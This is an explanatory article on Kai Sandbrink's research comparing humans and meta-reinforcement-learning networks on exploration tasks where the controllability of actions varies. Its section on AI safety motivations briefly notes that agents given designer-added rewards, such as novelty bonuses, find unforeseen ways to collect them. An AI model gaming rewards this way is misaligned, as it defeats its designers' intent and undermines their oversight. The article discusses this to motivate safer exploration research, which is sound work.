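# Kai Sandbrink's research on how humans and meta-learning agents explore

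## Background: the choice between exploring and exploiting, and Sandbrink's approach to it

Kai Sandbrink is a researcher in experimental psychology at the University of Oxford who trains artificial neural networks on small decision problems and compares their behaviour with that of people. Much of his doctoral work concerns the balance between exploration, or choosing in order to learn about the options, and exploitation, or choosing what already looks best. An agent that only exploits may settle on a mediocre option without learning that a better one exists, while one that never stops exploring never benefits from what it has learned.

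### A bandit with two arms

Researchers usually study this choice with a bandit task, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The player chooses repeatedly among several arms and has to try them to learn how much reward each one gives.

A player has to choose between two arms. Arm A always gives a reward of 6. Arm B also gives a constant reward, but the player has not tried it and knows only that the reward is equally likely to be 9 or 1. B gives 5 on average, so a player with one pull left should choose A. With ten pulls left, the player should try B first, because learning its reward makes up for the lower average reward on that pull. Always choosing A earns 60. Trying B once earns 5 on average, and the player can then stay with B if it gives 9 or switch to A if B gives 1. The remaining nine pulls earn an average of 7.5 each, which brings the expected total to 72.5.

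Most bandit tasks are harder than this because the rewards are random, so one pull gives little information about an arm. Exact solutions exist only for restricted cases, so engineers often use rules of thumb. An "ε-greedy" player picks an arm at random with a fixed probability ε and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) adds a bonus to each arm's average, and the bonus shrinks as the player samples that arm more often. With both rules, a designer must decide beforehand how strongly to favour exploration.

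An ordinary bandit also makes it hard for a psychologist to tell why a player chose a particular pull, because every pull both earns and informs. In an "observe or bet" task, the player either watches an outcome and earns nothing, or bets and earns a reward without seeing it. Eunice Yiu, Sandbrink and Alison Gopnik gave such a task to 56 children aged five to seven in 2023. According to the abstract in the publications list on Sandbrink's website, the children observed significantly more than either near-optimal mathematical solutions or trained networks did. They also hedged by placing some bets on the door for which they had less evidence. This hedging evens out the total reward, and experimenters could not have seen it in a standard bandit.

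### Learning in the weights and learning in the activity

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with such problems. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) defines a reinforcement learning algorithm as one that learns a policy, which is a function that takes the current state of the environment and returns a probability for each available action. Each action produces a reward, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, often with later rewards discounted. A bandit is about the simplest case because its state never changes, so a policy for a player without memory is just a set of probabilities over the arms.

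When a neural network computes the policy, it learns by adjusting its weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to make actions that led to reward more probable. This works, but it is slow, and it is an odd model of how people learn. Sandbrink and Summerfield (2024), in *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks*, point out that training drives a network towards a fixed solution, after which nothing pushes it to change its policy. If someone swaps the arms, people switch within a handful of pulls, but a network that has learned to pull the left arm keeps pulling it until many more weight changes have undone the habit.

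Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) avoids this problem by training one network on many related tasks. Beck and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot chef. Pots and spices sit in different places in every kitchen. A robot trained in one kitchen learns the layout of that kitchen, but training in many can teach it how to find its way around a new one.

To train a network on bandits, the training program creates a new bandit with randomly drawn payoffs, and the network plays it for a set number of pulls, called a lifetime or trial. At each pull, the network receives its previous action and the resulting reward as input. The network is recurrent, meaning that part of its activity feeds back into it at the next step, so it retains traces of earlier pulls. Sandbrink uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent design with internal gates that regulate what the memory keeps and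 discards. The network uses this memory and the new input to compute a probability for each arm, and the program draws the next pull from those probabilities. After a batch of lifetimes, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward. The memory is wiped before each new bandit. After many thousands of bandits, the researcher freezes the weights.

The network can still learn after its weights are frozen. On a new bandit task, it tries several arms, its activity comes to reflect the rewards they gave, and it increasingly chooses the good ones. Sandbrink and Summerfield describe this fast learning in the network's activity as "in context", and distinguish it from the slow learning "in weights" that happens during training. Machine-learning researchers call the slow process the outer loop and the fast one the inner loop.

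Past rewards have to be among the inputs because the identity of the task is hidden. Two bandits look exactly alike until the player pulls an arm, and only the record of actions and payoffs tells them apart. In symbols, training looks for the weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim p(M)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]\right],$$

where $M$ is a task drawn from the training distribution $p(M)$, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. No term in this expression rewards exploration as such. The network comes to explore only as far as early sampling raises the total over the whole lifetime. Changing what counts towards the total changes the behaviour: Beck and colleagues note that a free trial period, in which rewards do not count, leads to riskier exploration.

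Sandbrink and Summerfield also describe a formal link to Bayesian inference, in which meta-training gives the network something like a prior belief over the tasks it may meet. An experimenter can therefore shape this prior by choosing the training tasks, which is useful for studying mistaken expectations. But Beck and colleagues note that the learned procedure may do badly on tasks unlike those in training, and that meta-RL needs far more training data than ordinary learning. Sandbrink and Summerfield give a modest example of successful transfer from the "n-back" memory task, in which the player compares each item with the one shown n steps earlier. A network trained on the 2-back and 4-back versions can solve the 3-back version.

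Meta-RL also appeals to psychologists because brains seem to combine slow and fast learning too. Sandbrink and Summerfield cite work by Wang and colleagues, who related the fast component to activity in the prefrontal cortex. They also cite an experiment in which blocking plasticity in rodents' orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, during training on a bandit task impaired the animals' later adaptation to new payoffs. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, Simoens, Verguts and colleagues (2026) found that people's learning rates adapt on a fast and a slow time scale, and that the central orbitofrontal cortex may represent the slow one. Meta-RL also extends beyond bandits. In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits*, a recurrent network trained by meta-RL to choose its own "mental actions" made selections consistent with human eye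 fixations.

Both systems learn at two speeds, but these parallels do not make an LSTM a model of how a person acquired the ability to learn. Sandbrink, Christian and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Can reinforcement learning model learning across development?*, arguing that meta-training takes so much trial and error that it is a poor fit for the course of a single life. They propose two learners, one working within a lifetime and one across lifetimes.

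### Control, change and chance

Suppose arm A has been paying well and the next pull on it pays nothing. The lever may have slipped so that the pull never took effect, A may have become a bad arm, or A may be as good as ever and this was bad luck. The right response differs in each case, and much of Sandbrink's work depends on distinguishing the three.

Controllability is how far an agent's choices determine what happens in its environment. Sandbrink and Summerfield give the example of a tennis player who keeps serving faults. More practice will help if the player is undertrained, but not if high wind is causing the faults. Sandbrink's 2026 study measures controllability as efficacy, the probability that a chosen action goes ahead without random perturbation. Suppose efficacy is $e$ and a randomly picked arm replaces the chosen one whenever a choice fails. If arms A and B give average rewards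 of $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the expected gain from choosing A over B is $e(\mu_A - \mu_B)$. Exploring to find the better arm therefore becomes less useful as efficacy falls, and has no benefit when efficacy is zero.

Volatility is the probability, at each step, that the options' payoffs change. The higher it is, the sooner information goes out of date. If volatility is $v$, the probability that an observation still holds after $n$ steps is $(1-v)^n$. After ten steps, this is about 35% at 10% volatility and about 0.1% at 50%. In a moderately volatile environment, it is therefore worth rechecking options that looked poor earlier. But more volatility does not always justify more exploration, because if every payoff changes at every step, nothing learned from one choice helps with the next.

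Noise is random scatter around a fixed mean. It makes each pull less informative, so a player has to sample more at the start. Halving the error of an average takes four times as many pulls, because the error shrinks with the square root of their number. But since the mean doesn't change, what the player has learned stays valid, and a player who has sampled enough can stop exploring.

The three often occur together. The fluctuating bandit in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* has four doors and 200 trials. Outcomes are noisy because each door yields gains and losses only with some probability. These probabilities also drift during the task, so participants have to keep learning until the end. However, participants' choices take effect, so the task does not vary controllability.

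Low controllability is especially easy to mistake for noise. When half of all pulls on A turn into pulls on a random arm, the rewards after choosing A are a mixture of A's and B's. To a player who sees only choices and rewards, the arms look erratic and similar to each other. Evidence about the action itself helps the player tell the two cases apart, since a player who notices the lever slip has no reason to think worse of A. Sandbrink and Summerfield report that standard meta-trained networks failed to adjust to differences in efficacy, while networks that also learned to predict their own efficacy succeeded. Neuroscientists are looking for the corresponding mechanisms in people. The University of Oxford's *Brain imaging study reveals how we decide whether we are in control* (2026) announced an imaging and stimulation study that identified brain mechanisms for distinguishing the consequences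 of one's own actions from those of circumstance.

### Career and order of the papers

According to Sandbrink's *cv*, he took degrees in biotechnology, environmental engineering and mathematics at ETH Zurich and a master's in neural systems and computation, also in Zurich, then spent two years on a master's in China studies at Peking University. He began his DPhil (Oxford's name for a PhD) in 2022. The University of Oxford's *Kai Sandbrink* page lists Christopher Summerfield as his supervisor and Wulfram Gerstner of EPFL, the Swiss federal institute in Lausanne, as his external supervisor. Sandbrink was a visiting researcher at EPFL in 2024 and 2025.

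His current position is less clear. The department's undated page lists him as a DPhil candidate, and his CV gives the dates of the degree as 2022 to 2026. Neither mentions a later post.

For a 2023 *eLife* paper on the sense of body position, Sandbrink and his co-authors simulated muscle signals from an arm tracing letters. They trained some networks to recover the arm's movement from these signals and others to recognise the letter, then compared the units inside the networks with neurons in primates. His later research on exploration takes the same approach of training a network to perform a task, then checking whether it resembles the biological system in ways that the training did not directly impose.

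That research has run along two lines, and the work on learning over a lifetime is the older one. It began in 2022 during a summer fellowship at PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems), which brings researchers from the natural and social sciences into AI safety. Sandbrink and four co-authors, including the writer Brian Christian and the philosopher Patrick Butlin, published the work at the Cognitive Science Society's 2024 conference. A shorter version, *Using adaptive intrinsic motivation in RL to model learning across development* (2024), followed at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

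Sandbrink and Summerfield first presented the work on controllability in a 2023 conference paper, *Learning the Value of Control with Deep RL*. Oxford Talks lists a joint talk by the two, "Meta-training neural networks to control themselves", at the Oxford Neurotheory Forum in May 2024. Their June 2024 review summarised the main simulation results. Sandbrink, Hunt and Summerfield (2024) posted the full study, *Understanding human meta-control and its pathologies using deep neural networks*, as a preprint on 5 September 2024. They posted revised versions on 21 April 2025 and 30 January 2026, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) published the article on 3 March 2026.

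In the abstract on Sandbrink's website, dated September 2024, networks that misjudge control develop pathologies "matching" those of people with depressive, anxious or compulsive traits. The claim is weaker in the later PNAS abstract, where the phrase is "partially matching".

### What he wants from the work for AI safety

Sandbrink describes his interest in AI safety in *Kai Sandbrink*, an undated profile for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from advanced technology. He wrote it while the controllability paper was under review at *Nature Neuroscience*, before PNAS published it. In the profile, he also lists an affiliation with Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, and an interest in cooperation between East and West on AI safety and governance.

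Deep learning systems often make confident judgements that are wrong, and this matters more as they act more independently. Sandbrink wants agents to recognise when they lack the information for a decision, so that they can ask a human or hold off. He presents the network that predicts its own efficacy as a step towards this, but it addresses only uncertainty about whether an action will take effect. An agent can have perfect control over its actions and still not know which one is right. He writes that he is working on extending the algorithm to other kinds of uncertainty.

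The other aim is safe exploration without hand-written rewards. Rewards from the environment are often too rare to learn from, so designers add their own, such as rewards for novelty, and agents then find ways to collect these that the designers did not foresee. In his PIBBSS project, Sandbrink studied whether meta-learning could instead prompt agents to explore, and do so before they act, when a dangerous action can still be avoided. At the time of the profile, he was supervising a student at EPFL on extensions of the project.

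Both remain aims. Sandbrink writes that he would like to develop safety applications more directly, and the bandit tasks in his papers include no human for the network to consult and no arm that does lasting damage.

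## Adapting exploration to controllability: the task, the people and the network

In *Understanding human metacontrol and its pathologies using deep neural networks*, Sandbrink, Hunt and Summerfield (2026) tested whether people and networks adapt when the controllability of their actions changes. They use "metacontrol" to mean the ability to judge how much effort or information-gathering is worthwhile, given how controllable the environment is.

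### The observe-or-bet task

Sandbrink and Summerfield describe the task in their 2024 review. It extends "observe or bet", a task the psychologists Amos Tversky and Ward Edwards used in 1966. In the original task, players see an outcome only when they observe and earn a reward only when they bet. The extended version adds random perturbations that change some of the player's bets, with efficacy fixed within each block of trials.

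The numbers in this example are illustrative. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, and the other with probability 0.2. Exactly one arm gives the reward on each trial. The player does not know which arm is better, and ten trials remain. A perturbed bet goes to a random arm. A player who bets on all ten trials without learning which arm is better earns 0.5 per bet on average, or 5 in total.

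Now suppose the player observes once and then bets nine times on the arm that paid. That arm is the better one with probability 0.8, so a bet that goes ahead as intended pays $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$ on average. A perturbed bet still pays 0.5. With efficacy $e$, the nine bets earn

$$9\,[\,0.68e + 0.5(1-e)\,] = 4.5 + 1.62e.$$

This is more than 5 only if $e$ exceeds about 0.31. At full efficacy, observing once raises the expected total to 6.12, and at zero efficacy it lowers the total to 4.5.

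Efficacy also affects how long it is worth observing. With fifty trials left, a single observation pays for itself once efficacy exceeds about 0.06. Observing three times and backing the arm that paid more often is better still, but only above an efficacy of about 0.43. (Two observations are no better than one, because the second either confirms the first or leaves a tie.)

The player also has to estimate the efficacy. Bets hide their rewards, so the player has to compare the arm they chose with the arm the bet reached. In the example, a perturbed bet still reaches the chosen arm half the time by luck, so mismatches occur at a rate of $(1-e)/2$. Two mismatches in ten bets would suggest an efficacy of 0.6, with a standard error of about 0.25, so a good estimate requires many bets. Betting is also no longer pure exploitation, because it gives information about control, though none about the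 payoffs.

### A network that predicts its own efficacy

A standard meta-RL network can learn the observe-or-bet task when every bet takes effect. In *To observe or to bet?*, Yiu, Sandbrink and Gopnik (2024) trained five such networks on a game with two doors and 12 trials. At each step, the network received its previous action, the time remaining and any payout it had just observed. This input passed through an LSTM layer of 48 units and then a layer of 24 units to three outputs, the probabilities of observing, betting left and betting right.

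The training algorithm, REINFORCE, makes actions more probable when they lead to more reward than a baseline. Yiu and colleagues set the baseline at 1/3, the average reward of a random action, because a third of random actions are observations, which give no reward, and the rest are bets, which are rewarded half the time. Training ran for 500,000 games. A bonus for random choices, which fell to zero over the first 150,000 games, discouraged the networks from settling on a strategy too early. All five networks learned to play almost optimally, observing once at the start and then betting on the rewarded door.

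*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* also suggests that meta-RL can teach a network when information is worth gathering. The network's "mental actions" leave the environment unchanged and only generate information for a later decision. In Sandbrink's task, the standard networks failed because efficacy varied.

Sandbrink and Summerfield solved this by adding a single unit that learns to predict efficacy. This unit is a linear read-out, meaning that it computes a weighted sum of the activity in the LSTM. An "actor", the part of the network that chooses actions, then receives both the LSTM's activity and the prediction. If $h_t$ is the activity at step $t$, the prediction $\hat{e}_t$ and the action probabilities $\pi_t$ are

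$$\hat{e}_t = w^\top h_t + b, \qquad \pi_t = \text{actor}(h_t, \hat{e}_t),$$

where $w$ and $b$ are weights that the unit learns. The network thus learns from two sources, the reward and the error in its prediction.

In the PNAS abstract, Sandbrink and colleagues describe the agents as predicting "action prediction errors" (mismatches between intended and executed actions) rather than efficacy. The two descriptions are compatible. If the training program codes each bet as 1 when a perturbation occurred and 0 when it did not, a unit that minimises its squared error on these codes will learn to output the probability of a perturbation. That probability is $1-e$, so predicting the errors is equivalent to estimating efficacy.

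The standard agent learns from reward, and it may have failed to adapt to efficacy because adapting earns only slightly more reward. In the ten-trial example, if efficacy is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, an agent that always observes once earns 5.31 on average. An agent that knows the efficacy from the start, and observes only when it is worthwhile, earns 5.39. The difference is less than 0.08, whereas luck alone gives the total of a single game a standard deviation of about 1.5 to 2.5. The size of the gap depends on the payoffs and the number of trials, but a training algorithm that uses only rewards may have very little to learn from, while the prediction unit can learn from every bet.

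### How people and networks behaved

According to Sandbrink and Summerfield, the networks with the added unit mirrored human performance. Both people and networks observed more when efficacy was higher. The review shows the networks' rewards and observation counts at each efficacy level, averaged over five separately trained networks. Sandbrink and colleagues write in the PNAS abstract that the networks' signatures of metacontrol "closely resembled" those of people.

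It is hard to judge how close the resemblance was, because neither the abstract nor the review gives the number of participants, the efficacy levels or any effect sizes. Neither mentions varying volatility, so it is unclear whether participants had to track changing payoffs as well as changing control.

The experiment by Yiu and colleagues, which had no perturbed bets, shows why averages would not be enough evidence on their own. They tested 75 children aged five to seven and 60 adults. The better door paid with a probability of 1, 0.75 or 0.5, depending on the group, and participants heard only a verbal description of how predictable it was. For a player who knows the exact probability, the best number of observations is one when it is 1 or 0.75, and none when it is 0.5. Adults averaged 1.15, 1.70 and 1.35 observations, respectively.

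The first of these averages is close to the optimum, but 8 of the 20 adults in that condition never observed. The other 12 must therefore have averaged about 1.9 observations, nearly twice the optimum. Adults also spread their observations over the game, while the networks observed only on the first trial. A network can match a group's average without behaving like any of its members, so a study would also have to compare when individuals observe and how much they differ from each other to establish a close resemblance.

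Yiu and colleagues also fitted a model of how people decide when to stop observing. The player keeps a running tally $k_t$ of the evidence for one door over the other:

$$k_t = x_t + (1-\alpha)\,k_{t-1}.$$

Here $x_t$ is $+1$ if the player observes the left door paying, $-1$ if the player observes the right door paying and $0$ after a bet, and $\alpha$ is the rate of forgetting. The player starts betting when the tally passes a threshold, which falls towards the end of the game as information loses its value. The model fitted adults better than children. It has no term for efficacy, but a natural extension would lower the threshold when bets often go astray, so that the player stops observing sooner.

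If the human adaptation to efficacy holds up in detail, its contrast with the experiment by Yiu and colleagues is another reason to take it seriously. In that experiment, neither adults nor children significantly changed how often they observed across the three payout conditions, even though the information was useless in one of them. People may be more sensitive to whether their actions work than to how predictable the rewards are. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this, and a 12-trial game leaves little room for differences in how often people observe.

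### The "sleep" task

An agent can also respond to poor control by trying to improve it. In a second task, Sandbrink and Summerfield gave players an extra action, "sleep", which raises their efficacy. The comparison between networks and people gave the same result as in the first task, but the relation to efficacy reversed, with players making less effort to gain control when their efficacy was already high.

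Another illustrative calculation shows why. Suppose a player with ten trials left already knows which arm pays with probability 0.8. Sleeping takes up one trial, earns nothing and closes half the gap between the current efficacy and 1. The player gives up one bet, worth $0.5 + 0.3e$ on average, and in return each of the nine remaining bets improves by $0.15(1-e)$. Sleeping is worthwhile only if

$$1.35(1-e) > 0.5 + 0.3e,$$

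which means that $e$ must be below about 0.52. A player with poor control has a lot to gain from sleeping, and gives up less by missing a bet.

The reversal, in which players slept more when their actions kept failing, counts against one simple explanation of the results. If low efficacy merely made players give up and bet, they would have slept less. The network learns from reward how to respond to its estimate of efficacy, and the estimate alone does not determine the response.

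Animals may also give up immediate reward to make their later choices more effective. Sandbrink and Summerfield cite experiments in which rats, learning to tell noisy images apart, at first spent longer on each judgement than would have maximised their immediate rate of reward. Over the whole task, they earned more than if they had maximised that rate from the start. This resembles sleeping, except that it improves the animal's perception rather than the reliability of its actions.

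### Efficacy in the network's activity

Sandbrink and Summerfield also examined whether the LSTM's activity represented efficacy. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the combined activity of many units varies most. The first two components represented the level of efficacy in the networks that succeeded, but not in those trained on reward alone.

The LSTM's activity must contain some trace of efficacy, because training pushes the network to carry this information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. But a linear read-out could also work with a weak signal in one of the minor components, so finding efficacy in the two largest components suggests that it organises much of the network's activity.

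The negative result for the standard network is weaker evidence, because a variable can be missing from the first two components and still be present in the others. A better test would be to train a new read-out on the frozen standard network and measure how well it recovers efficacy. Good recovery would mean that the network has the information but fails to use it, while poor recovery would mean that the network never learned to track efficacy.

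In the experiments with networks trained to misjudge their control, the false estimate changed what the networks did, which is evidence that the actor uses the estimate. Sandbrink and Summerfield suggest that tracking efficacy may let a network attribute an error to the right cause, as in the slipped lever example.

### Two meanings of "action prediction error"

Sandbrink uses "action prediction error" to mean a departure from intention, whereas other neuroscientists use it to mean a departure from habit. Sandbrink and Summerfield use the term in both senses in one review.

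Suppose a cyclist usually turns left at a junction. One day she decides to turn right and does so. This departs from her habit, but she did what she intended, so Sandbrink's signal would be zero. The next day she again means to turn right but skids and ends up on the left-hand road. Her action now matches her habit but not her intention, so only Sandbrink's signal would register an error.

The signals also differ in use, since a mismatch with intention is evidence about control, whereas a departure from habit can train the habit itself by strengthening whatever the animal tends to do. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) use "action prediction error" in the second sense in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, where "value-free" means that the signal does not depend on reward. Their finding therefore does not directly support the signal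 in Sandbrink's networks, despite the shared name.

### Whether the network needs the added prediction

Sandbrink and colleagues write in the PNAS abstract that deep RL agents "could only solve the task" when designed to predict action prediction errors. The review compares LSTMs with and without this extra prediction, both trained by policy gradient, a family of methods that includes REINFORCE. The results show that the prediction explains why one design succeeded and the other failed, but they don't rule out that other designs could also succeed.

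The standard LSTM seems to have the capacity to estimate efficacy. This takes little more than a running average of mismatches, which a recurrent network can store in its memory, and the added read-out is only one unit. The LSTM more likely failed because training on reward did not find this solution. If so, a larger network or longer training might also find it, as might training that begins with only very high and very low efficacy, where adapting increases reward most.

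The extra prediction could also help for reasons unrelated to control. *Predictive auxiliary objectives in deep RL mimic learning in the brain* (2023) found that training networks to make predictions as well as maximise reward made learning better and more stable, especially in networks with limited resources. An experimenter could separate this general benefit from the value of predicting efficacy by having the comparison network predict something else, such as the next observed payout. They could also give a standard network the true efficacy as an input. The difficulty would lie in estimating efficacy if the network then adapted, and in learning how to act on the estimate if it still failed. Neither the review nor the abstract mentions such comparisons.

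### From the network to the brain

Even if every artificial network needed the prediction, the brain might not. A network starts from random weights and learns one small game, whereas an adult already has decades of experience of actions that fail before the experiment begins.

Similar behaviour can also come from different mechanisms. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* gives an example from meta-RL. Earlier researchers had trained an agent on a two-stage decision task and interpreted its choices as evidence of model-based learning, which means planning with a model of the environment. A closer analysis of how its preferences changed from trial to trial found that the agent was more like a simple Bayesian learner. A similar analysis could test whether people and Sandbrink's networks update their estimates of control in the same way. More broadly, Guest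 and Martin (2025) argue in *A Metatheory of Classical and Modern Connectionism* that research using neural networks as models of the brain often fails to follow important lines of argument to their end.

Sandbrink and colleagues have also changed how they present the link to the brain. In their 2024 preprint, they wrote that their simulations show that error monitoring is crucial for inferring controllability. In the PNAS abstract, they assume it is important and use the simulations to investigate its "behavioral and neural correlates". The later wording fits the evidence better, since a simulation can show that a signal is useful without showing that the brain depends on it.

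There is good independent evidence that the brain produces a signal of this kind. The medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, responds when a person makes an error, even before any feedback arrives. In *Single Medial Prefrontal Neurons Cope with Error*, Michelet, Bioulac and colleagues (2009) recorded from single neurons in part of this region, the anterior cingulate cortex, while monkeys did a task that encouraged mistakes. Some neurons responded more strongly to a warning stimulus after an error than after a success, and these stronger responses were associated with fewer errors afterwards. But an error of this kind is usually the animal's own mistake, whereas the perturbation in Sandbrink's task comes from outside and does not indicate whether the player chose well.

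The same region may also assess control in another way. Ligneul, Mainen and colleagues, in *Stress-sensitive inference of task controllability*, found that people compare two models of their environment. An "actor" model predicts what will happen using their own actions, and a "spectator" model leaves those actions out. If the actor model predicts better, the person's actions must matter. Activity in the striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex tracked the difference between the two models' prediction errors. This method needs only visible consequences, not a separate signal that an action has misfired. Observe or bet hides the rewards of bets, so it is poorly suited to distinguishing the two accounts. A task that showed the consequences of each action but concealed whether the action had gone ahead as intended would distinguish them better.

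Lesion studies can test more directly what a brain region is needed for. In *Impaired rapid error monitoring but intact error signaling*, Maier, Di Gregorio and colleagues (2015) studied seven patients with lesions in the rostral (front) part of the anterior cingulate cortex. The patients' rapid brain response to errors was impaired, yet they could still report their errors aloud. People may therefore have a slower way of getting the same information. The sample was small, and the patients did not have to judge how much control they had. Giving such patients the observe-or-bet task would show whether they still observe less when their bets stop taking effect.

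## Misjudged control and differences between people

People differ in how much control they believe they have. Someone who expects their actions to fail may stop looking for better options even when looking would help. Sandbrink and colleagues studied such mistakes by training some networks to overestimate controllability and others to underestimate it. They compared these networks with people who reported depressive, anxious or compulsive traits on questionnaires.

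### Networks with a false estimate

Sandbrink's network passes its estimate of efficacy to the actor, so an experimenter can distort the estimate without changing the rest of the network. Summerfield (2023) described this in *Training neural networks to control themselves* as "misinforming" the network about how controllable its environment is. The abstract of the 2024 Oxford talk, posted on OxTalks, refers to biases in how the network computes action prediction errors.

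Training the prediction unit on altered data could create such a bias. If the training program recorded a fifth of all successful bets as perturbed, the unit would learn to output $0.8e$ when the true efficacy was $e$.

This bias might do no harm, because an actor trained on reward alongside the altered unit could learn to treat an estimate of 0.8 as full control. The bias would lead to bad choices if the actor had first learned to rely on accurate estimates, or if the distortion destroyed information, for example by making every environment look equally uncontrollable. The abstracts contain no explanation of how the researchers dealt with this.

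A network could also misjudge control because it trained mostly in environments where actions failed. It would start each new task with a low estimate of efficacy, then correct it. Suppose the initial estimate is 0.2 and carries as much weight as ten bets. If the true efficacy is 0.8, the estimate rises to 0.5 after ten bets and 0.68 after forty. A distorted prediction unit would instead keep producing the same error however long the task lasted. Experimenters could look for this difference in people by checking whether their mistakes shrink over a long block of trials.

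### What a false estimate costs

In the earlier ten-trial observe-or-bet example, observing once is worthwhile only if efficacy exceeds about 0.31, so a false estimate of efficacy could lead to the wrong choice. A player who believes efficacy is 0.2 when it is actually 0.8 will bet blindly and earn 5 on average, when observing once would have earned 5.80. A player who believes it is 0.8 when it is actually 0.2 will observe once and earn 4.82 on average instead of 5. In this example, underestimating control loses 0.80 on average, while overestimating it loses 0.18.

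In the "sleep" example, sleeping is worthwhile only if efficacy is below about 0.52. The player who wrongly believes their efficacy is 0.2 will therefore sleep when they should bet. If sleeping never changes this belief, the player will sleep on the first five trials and bet on the last five, earning about 4.0 in total. Betting on all ten would have earned 7.4.

The same false belief thus leads to too little information-gathering in one task and too much preparation in the other. An observer might call the first behaviour helpless and the second compulsive, so it is unsafe to guess which bias resembles which trait. Sandbrink and colleagues do not state in their abstract what the pairings are, which behaviours they compared, how strong the match was or where it failed.

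### The comparison with questionnaire scores

*Characterizing a psychiatric symptom dimension related to deficits in goal-directed control* shows how researchers can derive traits that cut across diagnoses. The researchers applied factor analysis, which groups items that tend to receive similar answers, to nine questionnaires and found three dimensions. One of them, "Compulsive Behavior and Intrusive Thought", drew mostly on questions about obsessive-compulsive disorder, eating disorders and addiction, so people with different diagnoses can score highly on it. Sandbrink and his co-authors do not name their questionnaires in the abstract, so it is unclear whether they used the same dimensions.

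Their claims about the biased networks have changed over time. In 2023, Summerfield wrote that the networks' behaviour resembled that seen in disorders such as depression and OCD. The abstract on OxTalks compares it to compulsivity and learned helplessness, the passivity that can follow events a person or animal cannot control. In the 2024 preprint, Sandbrink and colleagues instead compared the networks with people who reported certain traits. The wording later changed from "matching" to "partially matching" in the PNAS abstract, and the records of the revised preprints give no reason for this change.

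The PNAS abstract also replaces "environmental controllability" with "action controllability". The new term better describes the observe-or-bet task, which varies only whether bets go ahead as chosen.

A partial match could mean that only one of the biases resembled a trait, or that the resemblance held for only some behaviours. It could also be weak evidence, because on a single measure, such as the number of observations, a biased network can only score higher or lower than an unbiased one, and by chance the direction would agree with a given trait's effect half the time. A match across several measures and both tasks would be much more convincing, especially if the researchers had predicted it.

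### Stress can lower the estimate

An experimenter can alter a network's estimate of control directly, but has to change a person's estimate through experience. Ligneul and colleagues did this by giving some of their 54 participants electric shocks they could control and others shocks they could not. Everyone then explored an abstract environment with three shapes and three coloured actions. Under some rules, the next shape depended on the action, and under others, it depended on the previous shape. The rules were probabilistic and changed without warning.

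Occasionally, participants predicted which shape would follow a particular action and which would have followed another action. Giving the same answer to both suggested that they thought their action made no difference. The task offered no rewards, and its controllable rules were no more predictable than its uncontrollable ones.

After each step from shape $s$ to shape $s'$ through action $a$, the researchers' model updates its estimate of control using the difference between the probabilities that its "actor" and "spectator" accounts gave the new shape:

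$$p(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s).$$

Suppose each action always leads to its own shape, and the person chooses actions at random. Once the model has learned this, the next shape has a probability of 1 under the actor account and 1/3 under the spectator account, a difference of 2/3. If the previous shape fully determines the next one, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero. In a separate experiment with 50 people, this model correctly predicted 72.1% of participants' implicit judgements of control, compared with 66.5% for a model that tracked only the actor account.

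Inescapable shocks lowered people's estimates of control and made them rely more on the spectator account, to an extent that depended on their anxiety. Because the experimenters chose which kind of shock people received, this is better evidence of cause and effect than a correlation with questionnaire scores. It supports the idea behind the biased networks, that an estimate of control can be consistently too high or too low and affect later decisions.

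But this task measures a different kind of control from the one in the observe-or-bet task. The action always goes ahead, and control depends on whether the environment responds to it. The experiment also has no rewards, so it cannot show whether people who underestimate their control gather too little information or give up too soon.

### Control that costs effort or money

Control is "elastic" to the extent that people can gain more of it by spending more effort or money. A cyclist can shorten a journey by pedalling harder, while a bus passenger who has paid the fare gains nothing by paying twice.

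Two pre-registered studies, with 264 and 250 online participants, tested how people learn about elasticity in a treasure-hunt game. Players tried to board a train or plane to reach a treasure worth 150 coins. The first ticket cost 40 coins, and players could buy up to two more for 20 coins each to get extra chances to board. Anyone who bought no ticket or failed to board walked to the nearest location, which held the treasure 20% of the time. The game took place on several planets, which differed in how often one ticket was enough and how much the extra tickets helped.

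If one ticket gets a player on board with probability $p$, it raises the expected winnings by $120p$ coins, so it is worth 40 coins only if $p$ is above one third. Buying both extra tickets makes sense only if they raise the probability by more than another third.

Participants bought tickets more often on planets with high controllability, and bought more extra tickets where these helped. The researchers used a model to estimate what each person had believed before visiting any planet. People who expected high control tended to waste tickets on planets where none helped much, while those who expected high elasticity tended to buy extra tickets where one ticket was enough. The two expectations were almost unrelated, sharing 5% of their variance in the first study and 3% in the second.

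To relate these expectations to psychiatric symptoms, the researchers used canonical correlation analysis, which weights the task measures and the questionnaire scores so that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible. The correlation was 0.33 in the combined data, so the two sums shared about 11% of their variance. Choosing the weights this way can inflate the correlation, so 0.33 may be too high, but the relationship was statistically significant in both studies.

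On the task side, the expectation of high elasticity contributed most, while the expectation of high control had a smaller weight in the opposite direction. On the questionnaire side, an impaired sense of agency, OCD symptoms and social anxiety contributed most, and depression had a negative weight. The profile combined low expected control with a belief that gaining control takes extra investment.

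This resembles the player who keeps sleeping, but the mistake may differ. A network could estimate its current efficacy perfectly and still sleep too often because it overestimated how much sleeping helped. The observe or bet task cannot reveal this error because players cannot raise their efficacy in it. The sleep task could reveal it if experimenters varied how much each sleep increased efficacy.

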